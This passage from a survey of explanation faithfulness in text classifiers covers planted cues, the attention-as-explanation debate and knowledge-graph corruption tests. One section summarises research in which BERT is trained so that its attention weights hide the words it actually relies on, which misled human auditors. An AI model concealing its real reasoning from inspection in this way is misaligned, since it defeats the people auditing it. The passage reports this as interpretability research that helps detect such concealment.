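When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every test review that named the actor associated with the opposite sentiment. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label 80% of the time lowered accuracy by four points on reviews of the opposite sentiment. Ordinary collections of reviews could easily contain associations this weak, so the invented Spielberg classifier is plausible.

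Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the name affected the label. GPT-2 has many attention heads, which move information between words, each using its own attention weights. A few heads in the late layers gave extra weight to the planted name and shifted the output towards the label associated with it. A misleading name reduced accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the researchers switched off such heads. This is good evidence that the heads produced most of the effect, although later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

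This led to a new scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each relevant head, it multiplies the attention weight on a word by how much the word's vector, after passing through the head, favours one label over the other. The test compared scores for the planted name with scores for a random name in the same reviews. The new method and LIME both separated the names better than integrated gradients, and the new method left a wider gap than LIME between the two sets of scores. However, the evidence that it works is limited to names. If a network gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the method could misleadingly give the full stop the highest score.

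*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small insertion or removal and checked whether SHAP picked out the features inside a language model that the edit affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for removals.

### From planted cues to ordinary reviews

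A tester who plants a cue knows what to look for, but someone examining a real classifier usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) assesses explanations of models with planted cues as if the user didn't know about the cues. The explanations were ineffective at revealing them, especially when the cues were hard to see, such as a blurred background in a picture. Some attributions also indicated reliance on a cue that the model didn't use. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models trained with and without a cue and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues.

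Ordinary sentiment is also harder to study because there may be no single cue to find. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched SST-2 and IMDB for word patterns associated with one label. It found ten in each dataset, and on average they predicted their label correctly more than 80% of the time. Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test. For each, a language model rewrote reviews to remove the pattern while keeping the sentiment, and BERT then classified both versions.

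None of the 13 patterns had a significant effect. On average, removing a pattern changed the label's probability by 0.003 in SST-2 and 0.007 in IMDB. The same procedure showed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the procedure can detect reliance when a pattern matters by itself.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result, because words of praise are how a positive opinion appears in a text. The result doesn't mean that BERT ignores such words, since changing "superb" to "excellent" should leave the probability about the same even in a classifier that relies heavily on praise. The test covered one network and one training run, but it shows why planted cues are easier than real ones. In a review with a dozen mildly favourable phrases, the right explanation may be that each contributed a little, in which case no short list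 of words is correct. Finding #0 every time doesn't show that a method can divide the credit properly among those phrases.

Tests with planted cues are therefore better for rejecting explanation methods than for approving them. A method that can't find the one token that decides the label is a poor choice for subtler cases, at least on the kind of network tested.

### Different attention weights with the same prediction

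Many knowledge-based systems use attention weights to decide which words or concepts to explain. Researchers dispute whether these weights show what a classifier relied on. In the classifiers at the centre of the dispute, an encoder first turns each word t into a vector h_t. The program then computes

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

p(positive) = σ(θ · h)

Here the α's are attention weights that sum to 1, θ is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. A large α does not necessarily mean that the word was responsible for the label.

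Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and sentence inference. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM.

The first experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking, attention and gradients agreed at about 0.39 on SST and 0.37 on IMDB. Agreement with leaving a word out was slightly lower. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, agreement with gradients rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on IMDB.

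Next, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even if the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The difference can range from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words, and it was often close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases.

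A made-up example shows how this can happen. The score is the weighted average of one number per word, v_t = θ · h_t. An LSTM mixes information from the whole sentence into every word's vector, so the numbers for "A gripping film from Spielberg" might be 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.2. Any weights, even all the weight on "from", then give a score between 2.9 and 3.2 and a probability of about 0.95 or 0.96. With the simple encoder, the numbers might be 0, 1, 0, 0 and 6, and moving the weight away from "Spielberg" would change the score a lot.

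The exceptions included records of patients with diabetes, for which changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't known to give the correct explanation, and that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations. They add that the network's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

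### What the alternative weights prove

The main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) was the point Jain and Wallace had just conceded. They had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, without regard to the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained classifier would produce such weights. The paper also argued that attention may be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make the original false.

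This second argument is weaker when the question is faithfulness. A person who says the label is negative because of "waste" usually means that the word made a difference, and the alternative weights cast doubt on whether it did.

Their experiments were more informative. They first set all the attention weights equal and retrained the classifier. The F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. They called SST a borderline case for the debate because learned attention adds so little there, and they dropped two collections of news articles for the same reason.

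They then trained complete classifiers to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original ones. This was possible on both sentiment collections, although on IMDB the weights couldn't move as far as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested without some cost to the predictions. To find out whether the new weights were as meaningful as the old, they supplied each set to a simpler network that processes words one at a time:

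| Source of the weights | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights were the most useful, so training had given them information about which words indicate sentiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless for explanation.

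However, the bottom row can also support the other side. The LSTM that supplied those poor weights had an F1 of 0.905 on IMDB, as good as the ordinary LSTM. A classifier can evidently label reviews well while its attention emphasises words of little use for judging sentiment. And the success of the ordinary weights shows that they mark words that are informative for the task, but not that this LSTM used those words.

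Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted part of the criticism. They found the low correlations convincing and advised caution to anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction in attention.

### Classifiers trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, combined the question about attention with a known right answer. They chose a set of forbidden words that the classifier needed for its task and added a penalty to the training:

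penalty = −λ · log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 if 90% of the attention is on forbidden words and 0.01 if 1% is. The classifier can therefore lower the penalty by moving its attention to other words, without having to stop using the forbidden ones.

In the sentiment task, each text consisted of a sentence from a film review followed by the neutral opening sentence of a Wikipedia article. The penalty applied to attention on any word of the review sentence. When that sentence was removed, BERT was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When it was included and there was no penalty, BERT was right 90.8% of the time, and the head that attended most to the review sentence put 96.2% of its attention there. With the strongest penalty, the highest share for any head fell below 0.001%, but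 accuracy was still 90.2%.

BERT must still have been using the review, since the Wikipedia sentence contained no information about the label. The researchers had also blocked the two sentences from exchanging information, so BERT's representations of the Wikipedia words couldn't have included the reviewer's opinion. Anyone who explained BERT's label by the words with the most attention would have cited words from the Wikipedia sentence.

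Smaller networks couldn't do this on sentiment. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, and a simple classifier with attention directly on word vectors dropped to chance under the strongest penalty. Both succeeded on other tasks, such as identifying the gender of a biography's subject from pronouns, where the researchers could see how they did it. The LSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words, and it still got over 99% of the biographies right when the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training. The simple classifier instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, which makes up for a small attention weight because a weight of 0.001 on a value of 3,000 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a value of 3.

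The altered weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at biographies highlighted according to the attention weights of classifiers that used gender to distinguish physicians from surgeons. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the weights were ordinary, and none when the weights were altered.

The experiment shows that a classifier can rely on a word even when its attention to that word is low. An auditor who can't inspect the training therefore can't rule out such reliance from the attention weights alone. Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty used here, so the experiment doesn't show how often attention is misleading by accident.

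### Where the dispute stands

The two sides never fully settled whether attention is explanation, partly because they meant different things by "explanation". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, say that the debate didn't conclusively prove or disprove the interpretability of attention. But the debate did establish that someone who cites attention as a faithful explanation needs other evidence that the highlighted words mattered.

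Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for the explanations that attention, gradients and LIME give for a small attention-based sentiment classifier. They concluded that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention does. One reason is that the attention weight α_t is never negative and doesn't include the value v_t, so it can't show whether a word pushed the label towards positive or negative. In their example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no other method did.

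*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) had already asked why anyone should use attention to score the importance of words when other methods exist for that purpose. Bastings and colleagues showed that those methods can fail too, so it is better to test whichever method is in use.

Some researchers are trying to make attention more reliable as an explanation. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines "efficient attention", a version of the weights that turned out to be the same in models with different raw attention but identical predictions. This removes the problem of different weights accompanying the same prediction, but the paper acknowledges that other parts of a network also contribute to its output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) likewise treats attention as an indirect influence and combines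 it with Shapley values and gradients. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a program to turn attention patterns into word scores that match human highlights. This should make the explanations more plausible, but the method does nothing to make them more faithful.

Attention can suggest which words or heads matter, and researchers should then check by changing the network and observing the effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this position in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, and it is probably the most defensible one now. Eshuijs and colleagues ran this kind of check with actors' names by switching off the heads they suspected.

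### When attention chooses the words to explain

Suppose a commonsense system looks up the word with the most attention in a knowledge graph and presents the result as the reason for the label. In the Spielberg review, it picks "gripping" and reports that gripping things are exciting. The classifier could still have relied on the director's name, because the vector for "gripping" may contain information about that name. The knowledge graph can't correct this mistake and may make it harder to notice by adding a convincing reason to the wrong word.

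The same problem can arise in SenticNet 8, which also selects words partly by attention, but not in FRESH, which deletes the words it doesn't select.

Attention over concepts is somewhat different. Zhong and colleagues' emotion classifier uses it to combine the vectors of a word's neighbours in ConceptNet. These vectors haven't yet been mixed with one another, so this case is more like Jain and Wallace's simple encoder. If the vectors are of similar length, the attention weights should therefore be a reasonable guide to which neighbour contributed most to the combined vector. They can't show whether the later layers used that vector at all.

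A planted cue could test such systems, but it would have to be a word in the knowledge graph, which has no facts about #0. For example, researchers could insert "umbrella" into training reviews so that it always appears with a positive label, then verify that the classifier relies on it. If the system explained the label by some other word, its selection would be unfaithful. If it chose "umbrella" but added that umbrellas give protection and protection is pleasant, it would have found the right word and given a false reason. The classifier would have learned the association only because researchers planted it, and training with the labels reversed would have made "umbrella" negative.

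## Corrupting the knowledge to see whether the prediction changes

Planting a word like "umbrella" can show whether a system cites the right word, but a knowledge-grounded explanation also cites facts about that word. Researchers can test whether those facts matter by making them false and leaving the text unchanged. Suppose a classifier labels "A gripping film from Spielberg" positive with probability 0.90 and cites the ConceptNet edge (gripping, Causes, excitement). We could change the edge to (gripping, Causes, boredom) and run the classifier again. If the probability stays at 0.90, the label probably didn't depend on the cited fact.

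The label may also stay the same because a second fact supports it, so the main experiments corrupt every fact in the graph. A changed label is ambiguous too. The classifier has never been trained on a graph in which gripping things are boring, so it may be reacting to an unfamiliar input, as classifiers may do when words are missing.

Most of this work concerns multiple-choice questions that require common sense, so its results apply to sentiment classifiers only by analogy.

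### A text encoder, a graph encoder and a path

The systems in question combine two networks. A text encoder T turns a question and one of its possible answers into a vector. A program also fetches the part of ConceptNet that mentions concepts from the question and the answer, and a graph encoder G turns this subgraph into a second vector. A small classifier C then scores the answer from both vectors:

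score(answer) = C(T(question, answer), G(subgraph))

The system does this for every answer and picks the highest-scoring one. A sentiment classifier could use the same design, with a review in place of the question and the labels in place of the answers.

The graph encoder computes its vector as an attention-weighted sum over paths in the subgraph, and the path with the largest weight serves as the explanation. For example, in one question a man decides not to print his cards because he wants them to be more personal, and the answer is that he chose handwritten ones. The system's top path is (print, Antonym, handwritten), which most people would accept as a reason for that answer.

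However, the text vector goes straight to the final classifier, so the system could pick "handwritten" from the wording of the question and still display the path.

### Five ways to corrupt ConceptNet

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested two systems of this kind, RN and MHGRN, with BERT as the text encoder. They trained each system with the real ConceptNet and then froze it, so that nothing in the network could adapt. Next they corrupted all the edges and measured accuracy again. Four of their methods are simple:

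- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen edges.
- **Relation replacement** gives an edge the relation that makes it least believable.
- **Edge rewiring** connects a concept to another concept that was not its neighbour.
- **Edge deletion** removes edges until only ten are left in the whole graph.

A separate program, trained to predict which edges belong in ConceptNet, scored how believable each edge is from 0 to 1. The average score measures how much of the original meaning a corrupted graph keeps. The real graph averages 0.94.

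The fifth method also replaces relations, but it learns which replacements to make. A program trained by reinforcement learning picks an edge and replaces its relation with one of the least believable alternatives. It gets a higher reward when the frozen system's predictions are closer to the correct answers, so it searches for a false graph that keeps those predictions accurate.

Raman and colleagues used two sets of questions. CommonsenseQA has five possible answers per question, and its writers started from ConceptNet. OpenBookQA has four answers per question and imitates school science exams. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

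| Graph given to the frozen system | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ConceptNet | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
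| Relations replaced by the learned method | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| *Separate system trained without a graph* | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |

### Reading the two question sets separately

On CommonsenseQA, the real graph adds about three and a half points to RN's accuracy, and every simple corruption removes the whole gain. Even swapping the relations does this, though it leaves every connection in place. The frozen systems were evidently sensitive to the content of the graph on these questions. Raman and colleagues summarise their results by saying that a graph can be corrupted extensively with little or no effect on performance, which is true of OpenBookQA but not of the simple corruptions on CommonsenseQA.

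The learned corruption, however, kept about half of the gain for both systems, although its graph was no more believable than the one from ordinary relation replacement. RN reached 55.21% accuracy with the learned graph, which had an average score of 0.322, and 53.42% with the relation-replacement graph, which had an average score of 0.329. The systems must therefore respond to something other than whether the facts are true. The learned method was built to find a corrupted graph that preserves accuracy, so this result shows that one exists, not that a typical set of false facts would do as well.

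On OpenBookQA, the corruptions made almost no difference. The clearest example is edge deletion, where practically every question has an empty subgraph once only ten edges are left. RN's accuracy was still 66.80%, compared with 62.00% for the system trained without a graph, so the facts that the system received with the test questions did not cause the gain of almost five points.

In another experiment, Raman and colleagues replaced the graph encoder's vector with zeros, so that the final classifier received nothing from the graph. On OpenBookQA, RN still scored 64.80% and MHGRN 66.40%, so more than half of the gain remained. Training the text encoder alongside a graph encoder may have made the text encoder better. The gain could also be partly luck, since the OpenBookQA test has only 500 questions and a margin of error of about four points.

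The zero vector probably did worse than the corrupted graphs because the classifier had never been trained on a vector of zeros, whereas it had been trained on the graph encoder's usual output for an empty subgraph. Raman and colleagues instead conclude that the corrupted graphs still contained useful information. That can't be right for the graph with ten edges, which did as well as the others.

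They also tested recommendation systems, which use graphs of facts about films and music. On film ratings, one of these systems, RippleNet, scored 97.46 with the real graph and the same with swapped relations. The score measures how well a system ranks films a user will like above others. Deleting edges lowered it to 90.22, slightly below the 91.30 of a system without a graph. RippleNet needed the connections between films but not the names of the relations, so an explanation that cited a relation would have included something the recommendation didn't depend on.

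### Counting edges instead of following them

If a false graph can be useful, the systems may be getting something simpler from it than a chain of reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *GNN is a Counter?* that the systems count edges.

They first pruned three systems of this design, including MHGRN, removing the parts of each network that it could do without. The systems performed just as well without the vectors that identify each node's concept in the graph encoder. Information about the types of nodes and relations was much harder to remove.

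Wang and colleagues then built a far simpler graph encoder. For each edge, it considers only the type of relation and whether the concepts at either end come from the question or the answer. It turns this into a number between 0 and 1, adds up the numbers along the edges, and adds the total to the score from the text. They also tried an even plainer version, which counts the edges of each type and passes the counts to a small network. With RoBERTa as the text encoder, the accuracies on CommonsenseQA were:

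| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 68.69 |
| With MHGRN | 71.11 |
| With QA-GNN, a more elaborate graph encoder | 73.41 |
| With plain counts of edges | 74.13 |
| With the sum of learned numbers | 74.48 |

The sum of learned numbers also beat QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, by 70.33% to 67.80%.

A system that counts edges can't distinguish (print, Antonym, handwritten) from any other Antonym edge between the question and the answer. The concepts matter only because they determine which edges the program fetches. A faithful account of the graph's contribution would be something like "one Antonym edge and two RelatedTo edges connect the question to this answer". Few people would find that a satisfying reason. The displayed path is more satisfying partly because it includes details that the count leaves out.

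This shows that counting edges is enough to get the same benefit on these questions, though it doesn't prove that MHGRN or RN counts them. *QA-GNN* (2021) provides evidence that graph encoders can do more than count when a task requires it. In a pilot test, its system had to answer logical queries over a knowledge graph, such as who is president of a European country that has not held the World Cup. It did significantly better than a language model without a graph encoder. Training an ordinary question-answering system doesn't reward this kind of reasoning if counting works just as well, and the same would be true of a sentiment classifier.

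Sometimes a system's design already shows that part of a path can't have affected the prediction. *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) mentions in an appendix that its path-based systems don't use the middle concept of a two-step path. In one of its examples, the question is why James plays the violin in his spare time, and the answer is "relaxing". In the path, a violin is used for some x, and x is used for relaxing. The system receives "violin", "relaxing" and the two relations, but not x.

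A two-step explanation of our film review might run from "gripping" through "excitement" to "pleasure". In a system of this type, "excitement" couldn't have affected the label, although most readers would take it to be the most important part of the explanation. We can establish this without an experiment by checking which inputs the graph encoder receives.

### Thirty questions and three raters

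Raman and colleagues also asked people about the paths. They took 30 questions from each set that MHGRN had answered correctly, and found the path with the most attention for each possible answer. Three people rated every path for readability, meaning whether it makes sense, and usability, meaning whether it is relevant to the question and answer. The majority rating counted. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

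| Graph | CommonsenseQA: readable | CommonsenseQA: usable | OpenBookQA: readable | OpenBookQA: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ConceptNet | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned corruption | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

In the question about the cards, corrupting the graph changed the path to (print, NotDesires, handwritten), which the raters found neither readable nor usable. But such clear contrasts were evidently rare. On CommonsenseQA, the raters found the corrupted paths about as readable as the real ones and slightly more usable.

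The ratings are not very reliable. Agreement between the raters was only 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also lists a usability rating of 2.0 for the real path about the cards, which is outside the paper's rating scale.

The low ratings for the real graph are still striking. They measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and they suggest that these paths are often implausible too. A few well-chosen examples, such as (print, Antonym, handwritten), can make path explanations seem much more convincing than they usually are. Most of the paths in this study don't fit the supposed trade-off in which a commonsense explanation makes sense to people but may be unfaithful.

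### Training with random facts

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, corrupted the knowledge during training as well as testing. They studied five systems that normally give a language model facts about the people, places or things mentioned in a text. They trained new versions that added randomly chosen facts, and others that added random numbers instead of facts.

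Their 12 datasets cover tasks such as finding the names of diseases, identifying the relation between two people, and answering questions about a passage. None of them concerns sentiment. These are some of the F1 scores in per cent:

| System and task | Matching facts | Random facts | BERT without added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 94.00 | 93.89 | 92.5 |
| ERNIE, types of things (Open Entity) | 75.33 | 75.37 | 73.56 |
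| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 63.79 | 63.73 | 66.00 |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 87.87 | 85.62 | 84.89 |

Random numbers did about as well as random facts, with 93.79 for K-BERT on medical terms and 75.07 for ERNIE on Open Entity.

K-BERT did better than BERT even when its facts had nothing to do with the text. Fu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the added facts work like the small random changes engineers often make to training examples to stop a network from memorising them. In support, they found that both matching and random facts reduced the gap between ERNIE's errors on training examples and its errors on new ones. ERNIE's lead over BERT on Open Entity may also come from its original training, which already used a knowledge graph.

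FewRel is an exception, with a difference of more than two points between matching and random facts. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the relations that the system has to identify are the same as those in the knowledge graph, so the added facts may reveal the answer. That would explain the higher score, but a system that takes the answer from a fact still depends on that fact, so an explanation that cited it would be faithful.

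### Corruption after training and during training

The two experiments test different things. When Raman and colleagues corrupt the graph of a frozen system, they learn whether that system depends on the graph's facts, which is what we need to know to judge an explanation of its predictions.

When Fu and colleagues train with random facts, they get a new system that probably learns to ignore the facts because they are useless. The original system may have used its true facts and still be no more accurate than the new one, if the text contains the same information. Deletion tests have the same problem when a model is retrained without an important word. Training with random facts can therefore show that the facts aren't needed for good performance, but not that a system trained with true facts ignores them.

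Fu and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing the individual predictions of an already trained ERNIE when it was given matching facts and when it was given random ones. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the predictions stayed the same. ERNIE's vector for the whole sentence, which its final layer uses to choose the label, hardly changed either. An explanation that cited the matching facts as the reason for one of those predictions would almost certainly have been unfaithful, at least for facts added after training.

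To test whether cleaner knowledge would help, they then replaced a graph of tens of millions of entries with short descriptions based on WordNet, a dictionary-like resource with about 117,000 concepts. For a news story about Grumpy Cat, for example, the program adds only that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. On FewRel, BERT scored 87.34 with these descriptions and 83.43 with random ones, and the scores varied little between runs. The difference was only 0.38 points on Open Entity. It was 5.5 points on TACRED, but the runs with random descriptions varied so much that this could be chance.

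The FewRel result shows that neural networks don't always treat added knowledge as noise. A small, tidy set of concepts, such as SenticNet's primitives, might therefore influence a classifier more than raw facts from ConceptNet do, but this would have to be tested on the classifier in question.

Fu and colleagues also tried their descriptions on ChatGPT, using 50 examples from TACRED. It gave 44 correct answers without added facts, 44 with a full set of facts from the large graph, and 46 with the short descriptions. A difference of two answers means little, and they didn't try false facts. That test would be simple to run on a language model that receives its facts in the prompt. A researcher could change a relation in the cited path, ask again, and compare the answers, without retraining the model. The false fact would be an ordinary sentence or triple, so it is less likely than a vector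 of zeros to disturb the model just by being unlike its usual input.

### When robustness is a virtue

Raman and colleagues point out that their results can also be taken as good news, because large knowledge graphs contain many errors and it is useful for a system to keep working when some of its facts are wrong. They found some wrong relations in the original ConceptNet, and a few of the corruptions happened to correct them.

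This defence is reasonable when only some of the facts are false. A careful person with five reasons for a conclusion wouldn't abandon it because one was wrong. MHGRN's behaviour on CommonsenseQA was somewhat similar. Its accuracy declined as more relations were replaced, and fell to the level of a system without a graph when 60% of the edges had false relations. With swapped relations, it fell to that level only when all the edges had changed.

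The defence fails if the answer stays the same when all the facts are false. The system may be robust, but the facts it cites weren't necessary for the answer. Developers can reasonably want a classifier whose labels stay the same despite errors in the graph, but if a label would have been the same without a particular fact, they can't present that fact as the reason for it unless they make clear that it was only one of several sufficient reasons.

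### Unchanged averages and changed predictions

A more serious objection is that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. RN answered about 334 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions correctly both with the real graph and with nearly all its edges deleted. If 40 right answers had become wrong and 40 wrong ones right, accuracy would have been the same, even though the graph affected at least 80 answers. Raman and colleagues report only averages, so their results don't rule this out. The ERNIE test rules it out for TACRED because it compares predictions one by one.

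Chan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, looked at individual questions. For each possible answer, they compared the probability from a system with a graph with that from a separately trained system without one:

usefulness = p(with graph) − p(without graph), if the answer is correct

usefulness = p(without graph) − p(with graph), if the answer is wrong

If the result is above 0.01, they count the graph as useful for that answer. For example, if the probability of the correct answer is 0.70 with the graph and 0.55 without it, the result is 0.15, so the graph counts as useful.

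On CommonsenseQA, a BERT system scored 55.44% without a graph and 56.65% with one, a difference of about 15 questions out of 1,241. But the two systems differed on many more:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both systems right | 46.01% |
| Only the system with a graph right | 10.64% |
| Only the system without a graph right | 9.43% |
| Both systems wrong | 33.92% |

On roughly 249 questions, exactly one of the two systems was right. If we judged only by their averages, we would greatly underestimate how much they differ.

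However, two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to the graph. Wang and colleagues trained their edge-counting system more than once and found that two runs were both right on only 69% of the questions. If each run was about 74.5% accurate, exactly one of them was right on about 11% of the questions, though the design and the data were the same. They used a different text encoder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, but perhaps half of the table's 20% could come from training two networks instead of one. Corrupting the graph of a single frozen system avoids this problem.

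Chan and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy, not to test faithfulness. They trained another network to predict when the graph would be useful and which parts of it to use. With BERT and a path-based graph encoder, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 56.54% to 59.87%, averaged over several runs. When they used random judgements of usefulness instead, accuracy was 55.24%. The network's judgements therefore contained information about when the graph helps, which would be hard to explain if the graph never made a difference.

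Their measure is flawed as a test of faithfulness because it depends on the correct answer, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. A fact that led the model to a wrong answer counts as not useful, even though it influenced the prediction. Removing the correct answer from the formula and recording any change in probability would measure influence instead.

### Reviews, sarcasm and emotion

The evidence on sentiment mostly comes from adding or removing knowledge, which is a weaker test than falsifying it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested *K-BERT*, which inserts facts into the sentence itself, on four collections of Chinese texts labelled positive or negative. In "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now", it adds a branch after "Cook" stating that he is CEO of Apple, and another after "Beijing" stating that it is the capital of China. A mask on the attention weights keeps each branch from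 directly affecting any outside word except the one it describes.

They used two graphs: HowNet, which breaks down the meanings of Chinese words, and CN-DBpedia, an encyclopaedic one. They also used two versions of BERT, the second of which had been trained on more text. The accuracies in per cent were:

| System | Book reviews | Hotel reviews | Shopping reviews | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
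| BERT | 87.5 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| with HowNet | 87.2 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| with CN-DBpedia | 87.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
| BERT trained on more text | 87.9 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| with HowNet | 87.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| with CN-DBpedia | 87.9 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the graphs have no significant effect on sentiment analysis, because emotional words are enough to judge a sentence's sentiment. The graphs did improve accuracy on hotel reviews by about a point with the first version of BERT, but this advantage disappeared when BERT had been trained on more text.

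These are averages for separately trained systems, so they don't show that the added facts left every label unchanged. But they make it risky to explain a label by one of the facts, since a classifier without the facts does equally well. Liu and colleagues say that K-BERT is more interpretable because people can edit the knowledge it uses. Editing helps to interpret a prediction only if the edits can change it, and the sentiment experiments give little reason to expect that they can.

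Sarcasm seems a more promising case for common sense, because the literal words often suggest the wrong sentiment. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2021), in *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?*, give the example "I loved the movie so much that I left during the interval". They used COMET, a language model trained to produce commonsense inferences, to infer what the person in each sentence wants and what happens as a result. A graph network then combined these inferences with the sentence.

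The statements didn't improve accuracy, which was 96.13% without them and 96.16% with them on news headlines, 69.09% and 67.88% on tweets, and 67.95% and 67.50% on Reddit posts. The systems with and without the statements also gave the same label to more than 90% of the texts in each collection.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi then blanked parts of the input to the trained system's final layers. Blanking the vector for the sentence changed the system's confidence by 27.99% on average, while blanking the commonsense statements changed it by 1.38%. An explanation based on the statements would therefore usually have left out nearly everything that affected the system's confidence. This test removes the knowledge from a trained system, so it is closer to deleting edges than to replacing relations.

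In a variation on the experiment, the final layers received only the vectors for the commonsense statements, and the system was still right 67.36% of the time. This doesn't show that common sense is enough to detect sarcasm, because the graph network had already passed information from the sentence into those vectors. With this route blocked, accuracy fell to 55.00%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Corrupting the knowledge in a classifier like this is therefore a better test if done before the graph network runs, since afterwards a vector labelled as commonsense may mostly contain information from the text.

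Conversations may depend on knowledge more than reviews do, because speakers often leave their emotions unstated. Zhong and colleagues found that ConceptNet helped their system detect these emotions. *COSMIC* (2020) uses commonsense inferences about intentions and reactions for the same task, and reports that removing features based on this knowledge affected performance. These results are good evidence that the knowledge contributes on average, but they don't show whether false facts would have worked as well.

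A corruption test for such a system has to suit its design. Swapping relations couldn't change the labels in Zhong and colleagues' emotion classifier, because it discards the relations' names. The tester would have to replace neighbouring concepts instead, for instance "party" with "funeral" among the neighbours of "friends". The classifier's attention weights also depend on how emotional each neighbour is, so the replacement should be about as intense as the original. Otherwise, the label might change only because the weights had shifted.

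For a sentiment classifier, the tester could make the cited fact point to the opposite sentiment in one copy of the graph and do the same to an uncited fact in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing (gripping, Causes, excitement) to (gripping, Causes, boredom) lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.88, and that an equally large change to an uncited fact about "film" has the same effect. The classifier is then slightly sensitive to its graph, but the cited fact mattered no more than the uncited one. If the first change lowered the probability to 0.40 and the second left it at 0.90, the explanation would have passed a demanding test.

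## Editing the input to test free-text explanations

Researchers can test a free-text explanation by editing the text that the system is classifying and checking whether the label and the explanation change together. When a system cites a fact from a knowledge graph, they can instead corrupt that fact and see whether the label changes, but a free-text explanation often has no separate fact to corrupt. If a system writes "Positive, because gripping films are exciting", the sentence could come from ConceptNet, from the language model's general training, or from explanations that people wrote for similar reviews.

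Researchers have edited inputs to test free-text explanations mainly on commonsense questions and on sentence inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The results apply to sentiment only by analogy, although the same tests would work on any classifier that explains its labels in words.

### Systems that write commonsense explanations

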